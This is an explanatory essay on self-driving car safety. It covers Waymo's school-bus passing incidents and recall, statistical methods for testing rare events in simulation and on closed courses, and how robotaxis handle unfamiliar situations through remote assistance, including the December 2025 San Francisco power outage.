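In September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street to the right of a school bus that had stopped with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the car crossed in front of the bus, close to students who were getting off, then turned left around it and drove past the stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17. Because Waymo's cars were then driving about two million miles a week, the agency concluded that similar incidents had probably happened before.

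Austin's school district has had cameras on all 519 of its buses since 2024, and by late November 2025 it had documented 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing a stopped bus. In one, the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

In its recall report to NHTSA, Waymo traced the behavior to a software update dated August 20, which changed how the system predicts what other road users will do. The cars had long been designed to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. With the new predictions, the software sometimes determined that a car stopped for a bus was in the bus's way, and the car drove on to clear the road. The update reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on September 22, when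 a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then went ahead.

Engineers found the cause in October, after noticing that such events had become more frequent. On October 30, Waymo decided to release a fix ahead of its normal schedule, and all affected cars had it by November 17, eight weeks after the first known case. The fleet drove roughly 16 million miles in those eight weeks. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

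On November 20, the district's lawyer wrote that five more violations had occurred since Waymo announced the update on November 5, though some of those cars may not have had it yet. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road when children travel to and from school. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA to Waymo, Topka (2025) asked whether the company had done so. Waymo refused and said that its fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). It announced the recall on December 5 and filed it on December 10.

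In early December the Austin school district offered Waymo the use of its buses and a parking lot. Waymo brought two cars, and the district supplied seven buses from different manufacturers for four hours. In School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transportation, said "another two or three violations" followed. By mid-January the district's count was 24. In a statement to FOX 7 Austin, reported in *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, Waymo said that it and the district had collected data together on light patterns and conditions, and that its cars' performance had materially improved.

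One of the January cases had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes an empty Waymo car on East Oltorf Street on January 12. The car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals, and the assistant wrongly answered "No". The car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus during that stop.

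On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether a recall's remedy was adequate. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) reports that it covers 2,895 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation system. NHTSA says that most of the incidents it counted happened after November 17, 2025. Waymo replied that it has made significant improvements and has had "no citations since March", according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post based on the agency's filing. The post notes that the query is not a finding that the fix failed, and that NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential.

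Both statements may be true. Most of the fleet ran the faulty release for only about two months before the fix was complete, and nearly a year passed between the fix and the query. Most incidents could therefore have happened after the fix even if each car erred much less often. Still, the count shows that the fix did not end the problem. Waymo went about seven months without a citation, but that period includes the summer holidays, and a citation requires someone to record the violation. The lack of citations is fairly strong evidence of improvement in Austin, where every bus has cameras, but much weaker evidence in cities without bus cameras.

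In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how many stopped school buses each of its vehicles had encountered. People outside the company do not have that number, so they cannot compare the cars with Austin's human drivers, who illegally pass a little over 7,000 buses a year.

### Why retraining can fail

School buses are common, so a shortage of data probably doesn't explain Waymo's problem with them. Waymo's fix changed whether the car prioritizes staying stopped for the bus or keeping out of its way. More recordings would not have resolved the conflict between those goals unless the labels showed that the car must wait.

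The cars may also have had trouble recognizing when a bus is signaling, which would be a different problem from the one in the recall. Collecting light patterns in a parking lot would make sense in that case. The question the car asked on East Oltorf Street also fits this explanation, since it had stopped and was unsure about the signals. The error that followed was a person's, so retraining the driving software would not fix it. If a developer used such answers as labels, the network would learn the mistake.

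A system that learns by imitating human drivers can also learn their mistakes. In recordings of East Oltorf Street, it would find five vehicles that drove past the bus. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua warn of a related shortcut, in which a network decides whether to go by watching the surrounding drivers instead of the reason for stopping. This would work almost everywhere, but it would fail where other drivers break the law.

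Retraining can also make the network overestimate how common a rare case is. Suppose one in 500 people standing in a junction with an arm raised is an officer directing traffic, and the developer shows the network officers 1,000 times as often as they occur. The network then learns odds of about 2 to 1 that such a person is an officer, instead of 1 to 499, and the car may start to stop for people hailing taxis. If the network reports probabilities, the developer can correct this by dividing the odds by 1,000, but a network that goes straight from images to a path has no such probability to correct.

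A small test can miss a fault that is still there. If each of Waymo's two cars passed a bus every two minutes, they made about 240 passes during the four hours in the parking lot. By the rule of three, 240 passes without a failure would rule out only failure rates above one in 80. If Waymo's cars in Austin met 50 stopped buses per school day, the 19 violations that fall would mean roughly one failure in 180 encounters. At that rate, cars with the fault unrepaired would have had about a one in four chance of getting through the session without an error. Seven buses in one lot on one day are also much less varied than the 519 on the road.

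Regression tests are meant to catch a release that breaks something that used to work, as the August one did. The public record doesn't make clear what tests Waymo ran on that release. It would have passed a test that places a stopped school bus ahead and records a pass as soon as the car halts. To catch the failure, the test has to keep running until the bus folds its stop arm away, and the simulated bus and children have to behave plausibly throughout.

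## Testing rare cases in simulation and on closed courses

A developer can simulate an encounter with a stopped school bus thousands of times overnight, with a child hidden behind the bus in some runs and another driver overtaking it in others. To estimate risk from the results, the developer has to know how often each situation occurs on the road.

### Why replaying recordings is not enough

Replaying old recordings to new software is the cheapest kind of simulation, but the recorded traffic can't react. If the recorded car braked late for a cut-in and the new software brakes a second earlier, the recorded driver behind keeps going at the old speed and hits the car, although a real driver would probably have slowed down. Replay can also hide a conflict. If the recorded car pushed into a gap and another driver let it in, that driver still gives way in the replay when the new software hesitates,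 so the test can't show whether the two would have got in each other's way. The recorded camera images also stop matching the car's view once it leaves its original path.

Closed-loop simulation recalculates the scene as the car moves. At each step, the simulator produces what the sensors would detect, the driving software sets the steering and braking, a vehicle model calculates where the car goes, and the simulated road users respond. This cycle often runs ten times a second.

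In *Sim2Val*, NVIDIA's Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared simulation with fixed traffic and with reacting traffic on nuPlan, a public set of driving scenarios. For how often the car came within a second of a collision at intersections, the correlation between the two was only about 0.43, so one result explained less than a fifth of the variation in the other. Other measures agreed better, but safety tests mostly concern near-collisions.

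Waymo needed the same kind of simulation to judge its test drives with safety drivers. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020), the company counted its actual collisions together with the contacts it predicted would have happened if the driver had not taken over.

### Making rare events common

Closed-loop simulation doesn't remove the problem of rarity. If an event occurs with probability p per run, the relative error after N runs is about

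√((1 − p) / (N × p))

For an event that occurs once in a million runs, an error of 10% takes about 100 million runs. Those runs contain about 100 events, with a standard error of about 10. (To be 95% confident of being within 10%, the developer needs nearly four times as many runs.)

Importance sampling reduces the number by making the event happen more often and then correcting for it. The developer changes the probabilities in the simulated traffic, for instance so that other drivers cut in more aggressively, and gives each run a weight:

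weight = probability of this run in natural traffic / probability of this run in the altered traffic

The estimate is the sum of the weights of the runs that contain the event, divided by the total number of runs. Suppose the event now occurs in one run in ten, and every run that contains it has the same weight, 0.00001. In 900 runs the developer sees about 90 events, so the estimate is 90 × 0.00001 / 900, or one in a million. The error is again 10%, so 900 of these runs give as precise an estimate as 100 million ordinary runs.

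Equal weights are the ideal case. If half of the event runs carried 19 times the weight of the other half, the developer would need about 1,700 runs, which is still a very large reduction.

The altered traffic can leave out a type of failure, which makes the estimated rate too low. Suppose the true rate is 1 per million, with 60% of the events coming from cut-ins and 40% from drivers running red lights. If the altered traffic is full of cut-ins but never contains a red-light runner, the estimate settles at 0.6 per million. More runs make this estimate look more precise but don't correct it.

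To avoid this bias, every run that could end in the event must remain possible in the altered traffic. Even that may not be enough in practice. If a red-light crash occurs in one altered run in 100,000, a developer who does 900 runs has less than a 1% chance of seeing one. If none occurs, the estimate stays at about 0.6 per million. If one does, its weight is 0.04 and the estimate jumps to about 45 per million. The method is correct on average, but almost everyone who uses it this way gets an answer that is too low.

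### From five cars to whole trips

O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues ran an early large test of this idea on a complete driving system in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018). They simulated about 2 kilometers of Interstate 80 in Emeryville, California, with five other cars whose behavior they had learned from recordings of traffic there. The rare event was a time to collision below a chosen threshold. To find the altered traffic, they simulated a batch of runs, shifted the probabilities toward the most dangerous 1%, and repeated. The resulting traffic boxed in the tested car, with the cars behind it going 20% faster.

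The altered traffic produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain simulation, a modest gain compared with the ideal example. The comparison leaves out the runs used in the search, which took 100 rounds of 5,000 runs for the driving system without a camera. In seven of the eight published comparisons, the altered traffic also gave a lower estimate than plain simulation. This may be chance, since most of the differences are within the margin of error and the comparisons overlap, but it could also mean that the altered traffic underrepresented some ways of failing.

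Longer trips with more cars are harder to test because the weight of a run is the product of one ratio for each decision the developer altered. Liu and Feng point out that the variance can grow exponentially with the number of variables, which limited most earlier methods to short scenes with few road users. For example, ten cars that each make ten decisions a second make 6,000 decisions in a minute. If each ratio is equally likely to be 0.9 or 1.1, the average squared weight is above 10^25, and a few runs would dominate the estimate.

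*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) solves this by leaving nearly all the traffic unchanged. One car makes a hostile maneuver at selected moments, with a probability that a neural network has learned, and all the other ratios stay at 1. The network learned by reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error. Most moments in traffic carry no information about crashes, so the researchers deleted them from the training data and joined the rest together, which is why the method is called "dense". In a demonstration where the network only had to cause crashes, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress on the same task.

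| Test | Plain simulation | Altered traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 meters | 190 million runs | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Three-lane highway, 25 kilometers | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car on a highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

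(Each figure is the number of tests needed to bring the margin of error down to 30%.)

For the first row, Feng and colleagues ran 234 million plain simulations and found that the two estimates agreed, including for each type of crash. Nobody could check the last two rows this way. In those tests, a real car drove on an empty track while a simulator fed it virtual traffic, an arrangement called augmented reality.

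When the network in the study trained on the traffic it was generating, the crash rate during training rose, which looked like progress. But the final estimate was below the true rate. Training on data from a fixed policy solved the problem. A developer without 234 million plain runs to compare with might not have noticed the error.

The same Michigan group has since turned the method into a proposed test that outsiders could run without knowing how the driving software works. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the group makes simulated human drivers crash realistically. Each driver has a small chance of overlooking one of the six nearest road users for a while. The researchers then scale the chances of different human errors until the mix of crash types matches real records.

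*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.93 crashes per million miles for simulated human drivers, against 3.00 in Michigan's records. The close match is partly expected, since the calibration aimed at real crash frequencies. Autoware, an open-source driving system, had about 3 crashes per thousand miles in the simulated town, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. Plain simulation could have measured a rate that high to within 10% in about 33,000 miles, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works for a system as safe as a human driver.

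The crash rate also leaves out perception failures, such as overlooking a fallen motorcyclist, because the simulator gave Autoware the exact position of everything around it.

Another weakness is how the method chooses hostile maneuvers. It ranks them by how common they are in natural driving and how likely a human driver would be to crash, using the human as a stand-in for the tested system. It therefore does not increase the frequency of a maneuver that people handle easily but the software does not. That maneuver can still occur at its natural frequency, so the estimate remains right on average, but a short test would probably miss it.

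Simulating whole trips revealed failures that nobody had listed. In one roundabout, Autoware replanned its path when another car edged in at a particular position, and then got stuck. The developers fixed this after the researchers reported it. Autoware also passed only 6 of 14 tests of basic skills. It never hit a pedestrian at a crosswalk, but it collided in 79% of the runs in which someone crossed elsewhere. The researchers test basic skills because, in a study they cite, more than 90% of automated vehicles' crashes involved neither unusual road conditions nor dangerous behavior beforehand. A developer that tests only rare cases could miss these.

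Other researchers have recently tried to make the hostile drivers more realistic. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) criticizes existing generators for unrealistic behavior, motion and frequencies. Its system looks up real crashes that resemble the current scene and uses them to guide the simulated road users.

### Generated worlds

On February 6, 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced the Waymo World Model, a simulator that generates its scenes with a neural network. Waymo expects it to help bring its robotaxi service to more markets, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026). Waymo built the simulator on Genie 3, a general-purpose Google DeepMind model that was trained on a very large and varied collection of videos and generates interactive 3D environments. After further training on driving,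 the model produces both camera images and lidar data in the form that Waymo's sensors would record.

Engineers can control the model in three ways. They can change the car's path, for example to see what would have happened if it had gone ahead instead of yielding. They can change the road layout, the traffic lights and the other road users. Or they can describe the weather, the time of day or a whole scene in words. The model can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what a Waymo car would have sensed there. A more efficient version can simulate longer scenes, such as a car squeezing past another vehicle in a narrow lane.

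The World Model's main advantage over older methods is that it doesn't depend on what the fleet has recorded. Simulators that reconstruct a scene from a recording produce broken images when the car moves far from the recorded path, because they have no data for what was hidden. The World Model fills in something plausible, but it may not be correct, and correctness matters more for a test.

Waymo's published evidence that its generated scenes are realistic is a set of videos, including a tornado, an elephant and snow on the Golden Gate Bridge. It has not published measurements of how closely the generated sensor data match real data from the same place, or of whether its driving software makes the same mistakes on both, though it may well have them. Outsiders can see that the scenes look convincing, but they can't judge whether the scenes are accurate enough to test a detector.

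One of the videos shows a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it. About ten weeks later, a Waymo car drove into the San Antonio flood. The ability to generate simulated floods did not prevent this failure, but it is unclear whether Waymo had tested the car's software on them.

### Closed courses and the attentive driver

Closed-course testing uses real physics and sensors, but it is slow and can't safely reproduce a high-speed crash. Waymo therefore uses its track mainly to record scenarios for its simulator. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes the process. Trained staff first practice with only one road user moving at a time, and the team marks lines that nobody may cross. The staff then act out the conflict at a safe distance, and engineers shift the recorded positions or speeds in simulation until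 the car has to brake or swerve urgently. Mannequins replace people where staging would be too dangerous, and scenes that no track can provide, such as a conflict with a light-rail train, are fully synthetic.

The standard is a model of a sober driver who is looking at the conflict. Waymo fitted the model's reaction time to recordings of real drivers, who respond faster when a surprise develops faster. Waymo also sets a faster reaction time for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for those with vehicles. The model tries braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps the best outcome, an advantage over a person, who must choose one. The software must do at least as well as the model on the number of collisions and serious-injury events, both overall and within each group of similar conflicts, so that a good result with other cars can't offset a bad one with cyclists.

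Waymo used crash reconstruction to check that the standard is demanding. Engineers work out how the vehicles moved in a real fatal crash, then simulate it with a different driver in one vehicle. When the attentive model replaced the driver responding to someone else's mistake, it reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%. The model sets a much higher bar than the average driver. But the reconstructions cover only crashes that human drivers had, so they leave out any kind that only an automated driver would have.

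Very easy and unavoidable conflicts add little to the comparison, because the software and the model get the same result. Waymo therefore slows the model's reactions in fixed steps and checks whether the model's failure rate in each group changes significantly. If it doesn't, the group needs more scenarios.

Expanding the operational design domain (ODD) also adds scenarios to test. Before starting driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix, Waymo compared streets there with those in suburban Chandler, Arizona, where it already operated. Large groups of pedestrians were 50 times as common in San Francisco as in Chandler, and people on scooters or skateboards passed close and fast 17 times as often in the two new areas. The company added test scenarios in which a pedestrian breaks out of a crowd, a scooter rider suddenly leaves a crosswalk and a person jumps from the back of a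 delivery truck.

The test covers only conflicts that someone else starts, so a system could pass every scenario and still make errors of its own, such as driving into a coned-off lane or past a stopped school bus. The scenarios are also not weighted by how often they occur, and Kusano and colleagues state that the result is not a crash rate. Waymo uses other methods to estimate crash rates, including simulated deployments based on recorded driving.

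### Checking the simulator against the road

A simulator that is easier than the road hides real failures and creates false confidence, while one that is harder makes engineers waste time on failures that would never happen. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies, 94% of which reported some check or measurement of the gap between simulation and reality. Only 61 combined different kinds of evidence, such as sensor data and safety outcomes. More realistic images don't by themselves show that a car would get the same test results on the road.

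The most direct way to check a simulator is to run the same software through the same scenario in simulation and on a track. Before each start of driverless operation, Waymo repeats about 70 of its simulated scenarios on a track. The simulator passes if it produces at least as many collisions as the track does, and if the simulated car is level with or ahead of the real one in most scenarios. Both criteria are conservative, but a collision total can hide disagreement in individual scenarios, as these invented results for 100 scenarios show.

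| | Collision on the track | No collision on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Collision in simulation | 7 | 5 |
| No collision in simulation | 3 | 85 |

The simulator produced 12 collisions and the track produced 10, so the simulator counts as conservative, yet it missed 3 of the 10 collisions on the track. A developer should compare the results scenario by scenario. Waymo's track check also uses only soft targets such as mannequins, because the car has to be able to hit them, so it provides little evidence about collisions between vehicles.

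Small samples are another limit on track tests. As a demonstration, Liu and colleagues also tested a Tesla running Full Self-Driving, version 12.5.5, on two skills, with a dummy car turning left in front of it and a dummy child crossing the road. It passed all ten tests. If the ten had been a random sample, they would rule out only failure rates above 26%, at 95% confidence.

A developer can also trace the source of the gap by replacing simulated components with real ones in stages. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compares pure simulation, a real vehicle in a virtual world, mixed reality and fully real driving. If the car behaves differently only when a real camera is used, the simulated images are the likely cause. If the difference appears as soon as a real vehicle replaces the simulated one, the cause is probably the model of the brakes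 or steering.

### Combining a few real drives with many simulated ones

An inaccurate simulator can still be useful if its errors are consistent. Suppose a car makes 100 real drives and its closest approach to another vehicle averages 10 meters. The developer simulates the same 100 drives and gets an average of 11 meters, but 1,000 other simulated drives average 10. The 100 drives were apparently easier than usual by about a meter, so a better estimate of the average on the road is 9 meters. If the simulator always gave distances 2 meters too long, the error would appear in both simulated averages and cancel when one is subtracted from the other.

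This technique is called control variates. With n paired drives, k extra simulated drives and a correlation of ρ between simulated and real results, Luo and colleagues give the variance of the best estimate as

(1/n) × (1 − ρ² × k/(k + n)) × variance of a single real drive

In a test of NVIDIA's simulator on drives through intersections, the closest distance to another vehicle had a correlation of 0.995 between real drives and their simulated counterparts. Combining 138 such pairs with 781 additional simulated drives gave an estimate as precise as 807 real drives would have. This gain in effective sample size depends almost entirely on the correlation, ρ. Even with unlimited simulation, the gain can't exceed a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²).

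| Correlation between simulation and road | Most real drives that one paired drive can replace |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 50 |

In a test with a four-legged robot, the correlation between simulated and real results was 0.07, and the simulator was practically useless. Training a small model to predict the real result from the simulated result and the commanded speed raised the correlation to 0.62, but the variance still fell by only about 6%, partly because the training used up some of the paired runs.

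The method works for averages of things that happen on every drive, such as following distance, but not for serious crashes. If none of the paired real drives contains a crash, the real results are all zero and cannot be correlated with the simulated ones. Luo and colleagues note that they estimate only average performance, and that the calculation assumes drives are sampled as they occur, while developers tend to collect the interesting ones.

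### Where the frequencies come from

A simulated crash rate is the sum of the crash rates in different situations, each weighted by how often that situation occurs. If closed freeway lanes are twice as common on the road as in the developer's data, the simulated risk from them is half the true risk, however many simulations the developer runs. O'Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate is most useful when the model of ordinary traffic is accurate, but add that the search still finds dangerous scenarios when it isn't. Finding those scenarios is probably the safer use of these methods for a new city.

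A failure in a generated scene can show developers a weakness to fix, but they can't use it to estimate the crash rate without an importance weight. Calculating that weight requires the probability of the scene occurring in real driving, which nobody knows for a scene such as an elephant on the road.

A situation that neither an engineer nor a model has produced counts as zero in the estimate, like the red-light runners in the example. Feng and colleagues varied the other vehicles and the shape of the road, but not the weather. A developer relying on such a simulator would get an estimate that leaves out crashes in fog, and might not notice because the margin of error would be narrow. The estimated unseen share of the developer's road data at least indicates how much is missing, but not how the car would behave in those situations.

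## Handling situations nobody prepared for

A developer can't train or test a car on every situation, so a Level 4 service depends on how its cars handle situations missing from the data. The car has to detect that something is wrong, reject a dangerous plan, slow down or stop in a reasonable place, and get advice from a person if it can't continue alone. All the large American services use this kind of human advice, called remote assistance.

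Koopman describes today's robotaxi as a hybrid of computer and human driver, and thinks the hybrid is safe enough only under four conditions. The car must recognize when it needs help. The remote assistant must understand the scene. The assistant must have enough time and enough control over the car to solve the problem. Assistants must also rarely make mistakes, because the car often has no way to catch them. He says every incident in the news is a failure of one of the four. This is a little too neat, since he can count any car that confidently does the wrong thing as failing the first condition, but the four conditions are a useful checklist.

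### Recognizing an unfamiliar situation

Koopman calls the first condition far from solved, because of the over-confidence he sees in machine learning. Part of the reason for it is arithmetic. A typical classifier gives each category it knows a score and turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

probability of a category = e^(its score) / sum of e^(score) over all categories

If the network scores an object 6 for pedestrian, 2 for cyclist and 1 for traffic sign, it gives a 98% probability that the object is a pedestrian. It would give the same probability for a loose horse that produced those scores, because it has no category for "none of these".

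Developers have several partial remedies. They can train a few networks separately and treat disagreement between them as a warning, though networks trained on the same recordings may have the same gaps in what they learned. They can also measure how far a new scene lies from the training examples. That should flag a frozen road, but probably not a road worker holding a stop sign on a pole, since everything in that scene is familiar. Lidar measures an object's shape and position, which lets a car steer around a mattress it can't identify but doesn't help it interpret an officer's gesture.

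All of these methods need a threshold. Suppose a car meets a new kind of hazard every 1,200 miles, as in World B after 200 million miles, and its detector also fires by mistake every 50 miles. About 24 in 25 alarms are then false. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but the detector then misses more real hazards, and the car drives on as if nothing were wrong. The Waymo cars that entered closed freeway lanes last fall are probably examples of such misses.

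### Checking the plan and slowing down

Waymo's onboard safety check is an AI-based system separate from the driving software. According to Waymo, it blocks any proposed path that would exceed physical limits, break traffic law or risk a collision. This should work well when the driving software plans a path into a visible object. It is weaker when neither system interprets the scene correctly. For example, an empty lane behind a row of cones contains nothing to hit, so the check would block a path into it only if it recognized the cones as a lane closure. A check that used the same list of detected objects as the driving software would also miss any object missing from that list.

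Slowing down is the simplest response to uncertainty. A car covers 100 feet in 1.7 seconds at 40 mph and in 4.5 seconds at 15 mph, so the slower car has more time to gather information. It also needs less distance to stop.

Speed also limits what a remote assistant can do. Koopman estimates that an assistant may need tens of seconds or longer to understand a complex scene, and in 20 seconds a car at 40 mph travels nearly 1,200 feet. The car therefore has to avoid a crash that is a few seconds away on its own, and the assistant can help only once the car has stopped or is barely moving.

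### When stopping is itself a hazard

The definition of a minimal risk condition lets a car stop in its lane. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who works on automated driving, has spent four years trying to get SAE to set a minimum standard for the condition. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he writes that if a car waiting for remote help pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not, its system is arguably Level 3. The car would then depend on a remote person to resolve the situation, much as a Level 3 car depends on its user.

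Baidu's cars in Wuhan showed the danger of stopping in traffic on the evening of March 31, 2026, when at least 100 of them halted at about the same time. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes a passenger whose car stopped on an elevated section of a ring road. He could open the doors but stayed inside because of the traffic. The car left the main carriageway only after somebody answered the in-car emergency call, and a 20-minute trip took nearly two hours. Nobody was hurt, but Caixin Global (2026) reported minor collisions and a suspected system failure that triggered safety stops. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought the cars had probably lost contact with Baidu's servers. If so, each car may have stopped as its designers intended.

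Moving to the curb after a collision can be worse than staying stopped. In October 2023, a robotaxi from Cruise, General Motors' now-closed service, struck a woman in San Francisco whom another car had knocked into its path. It stopped, then pulled over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. In 2026, a Waymo car that hit a child in Santa Monica stayed in its lane at first, although the risk of dragging was much lower because the child had walked to the curb. According to the NTSB, a remote assistant called 911 and later directed the car to the curb.

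A stopped car can also block other vehicles, including ambulances. In mid-November 2026, several Waymo cars stalled on flooded streets in San Francisco after heavy rain, according to Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026). The San Antonio car should have stopped short of deep water in April, but on a busy street, a car that does so blocks the drivers behind it.

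### How often the cars ask, and who answers

Nobody outside the companies knows how often their cars need help. Senator Edward Markey asked seven American developers in February 2026, and all seven refused to say, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

Waymo has published more than the others about its staff. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, as of February 17. The assistants answer specific requests rather than watching the cars continuously, and the driving software can use or reject their advice. About half of them work in the Philippines. Only a team in the United States can move a stopped car, by prompting it to creep forward at 2 mph. According to Particle News's summary of Waymo's letter to Markey, the software resolves most requests itself before anyone replies. If the number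 of assistants on duty had not grown by November, the 4,488 cars in that month's recalls would mean one assistant for every 64.

These figures roughly limit how many requests people could answer. If each request took a minute, 70 people working without a pause could answer 4,200 an hour. Waymo's cars were driving over four million miles a week, or about 24,000 an hour, so people could have answered at most about one request per six miles. The true rate is presumably well below that.

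The companies were more willing to report connection delays. Average one-way delays ranged from about 100 milliseconds at May Mobility to 300 for video and data going from Motional's cars to its staff. Waymo's were 150 milliseconds to its American centers and 250 to those abroad. Markey's office treats these differences as a serious risk and cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. For advice to a stopped car, I think the delay hardly matters compared with the seconds or minutes a person takes to pick up and understand the request. No company has published that time.

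### When the assistant gets it wrong

The January school bus incident in Austin is the clearest case of an assistant misunderstanding the scene. According to the NTSB, four other vehicles drove past the bus before the assistant gave the car the wrong answer about the bus's signals. Their passing may have made that answer seem more plausible. Markey's office asks whether a slow connection or the lack of an American driver's license was to blame. Neither seems likely, since the car was standing still and the assistant was in Michigan.

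All seven companies told Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. The car in Austin followed such advice, and it is hard to see how it could have done otherwise. It requested help because its software could not determine whether the bus was signaling, so it had nothing to check the answer against. A car can reject advice to drive into a wall, but this protection is weakest when the advice concerns something the software could not determine itself.

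Assistants' errors will also add up. If Waymo's cars got an answer from a person every 20 miles, which is only a guess, they would get 200,000 answers a week. If one answer in 10,000 were wrong, that would be 20 wrong answers a week. Most would do no harm, but for school buses, railway crossings and red lights, it might be worth the delay to have a second assistant confirm the answer.

Tesla's remote staff may drive the car at up to 10 mph. Of the 22 incidents Tesla has reported for its automated system, three were crashes with a remote person driving (Electrek, 2026). In July 2025, a remote driver took over a car that would not go forward, turned left and drove it over a curb into a metal fence at 8 mph. Another hit a construction barricade at 9 mph in January 2026, and the third crash happened later in Houston. A remote driver has control that a remote adviser lacks, but depends far more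 on the quality of the video and the connection.

### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person for confirmation first. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The confirmation requests came faster than staff could answer them, and cars waited in the road for a reply.

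Waymo recorded 1,593 stoppages, according to The Voice of San Francisco, and city officials say each lasted at least two minutes. Because one car could stop several times, the number of stalled cars may be lower than the 1,500-plus that some accounts report. SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services. One ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. The city's dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher was on hold for 53 minutes.

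Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. Smith, writing soon after the event, suggested that the staff might have had no good system for sorting and assigning more requests than they could handle. He also noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff would have had to free them in the right order, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage also knocked out cellular networks. A car without a connection can't get an answer, however many people are on duty.

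A calculation with invented numbers shows how quickly such a queue builds. Suppose 70 assistants each handle one request a minute and spend half their time on ordinary requests, which leaves capacity for 35 more requests a minute. Suppose also that 300 cars each reach a dark traffic signal after every two minutes of driving and request help every time. With instant answers, they would send 150 requests a minute. Because the assistants can handle only 35, each car gets an answer every 8.6 minutes and spends about 6.6 of those minutes waiting at an intersection. If the cars requested help at only one dark signal in five, they would send about 30 requests a minute, and most of the queue would disappear.

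### Why the usual estimates miss it

A single cause made hundreds of cars request help at once, so the Poisson formula, which assumes that each car's requests are independent of the others', fails here. If the company had used it to plan staffing, 70 assistants would have looked very safe. With an average of 35 requests a minute, the formula gives more than 70 in the same minute about once in 30 years.

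The mileage calculations have the same weakness. A power cut affects a whole city, so the number a service experiences depends on how many cities it runs in and for how long, not on how many cars it has in each. By the rule of three, showing that a fleet jams a city less than once in ten years takes 30 city-years without a jam. Three years of service in ten cities would be enough, whether the fleet had driven 10 million miles or a billion. However, a larger fleet makes each jam worse.

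Coverage figures can also hide the problem. After December 20, Waymo had recordings of more than 7,000 crossings of dark signals, but they all came from one city on one day. A test of one simulated car at one dark intersection would probably pass, so a developer would have to simulate the fleet, the staff and the phone network together to find the failure in advance.

### What changed afterward

Waymo suspended service during the outage, told its cars to pull over, and brought them back to its depots in waves. It then began sending them information about regional power cuts so that they cross dark signals more decisively. Waymo had set up the confirmation requests out of caution when the fleet was small. If the cars ask for confirmation less often, the queue gets shorter without new staff, as the calculation shows. But Waymo then relies on the cars' own decisions in situations where it used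 to want a person to confirm them.

At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's representatives apologized and described better surge staffing, a system for ranking urgent problems and more training for hotline staff. According to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), they would not say how many people the company had added or commit to feeding the city's "avoid the area" notices into its software. Since July 1, a state law has required companies to connect first responders to a person within 30 seconds.

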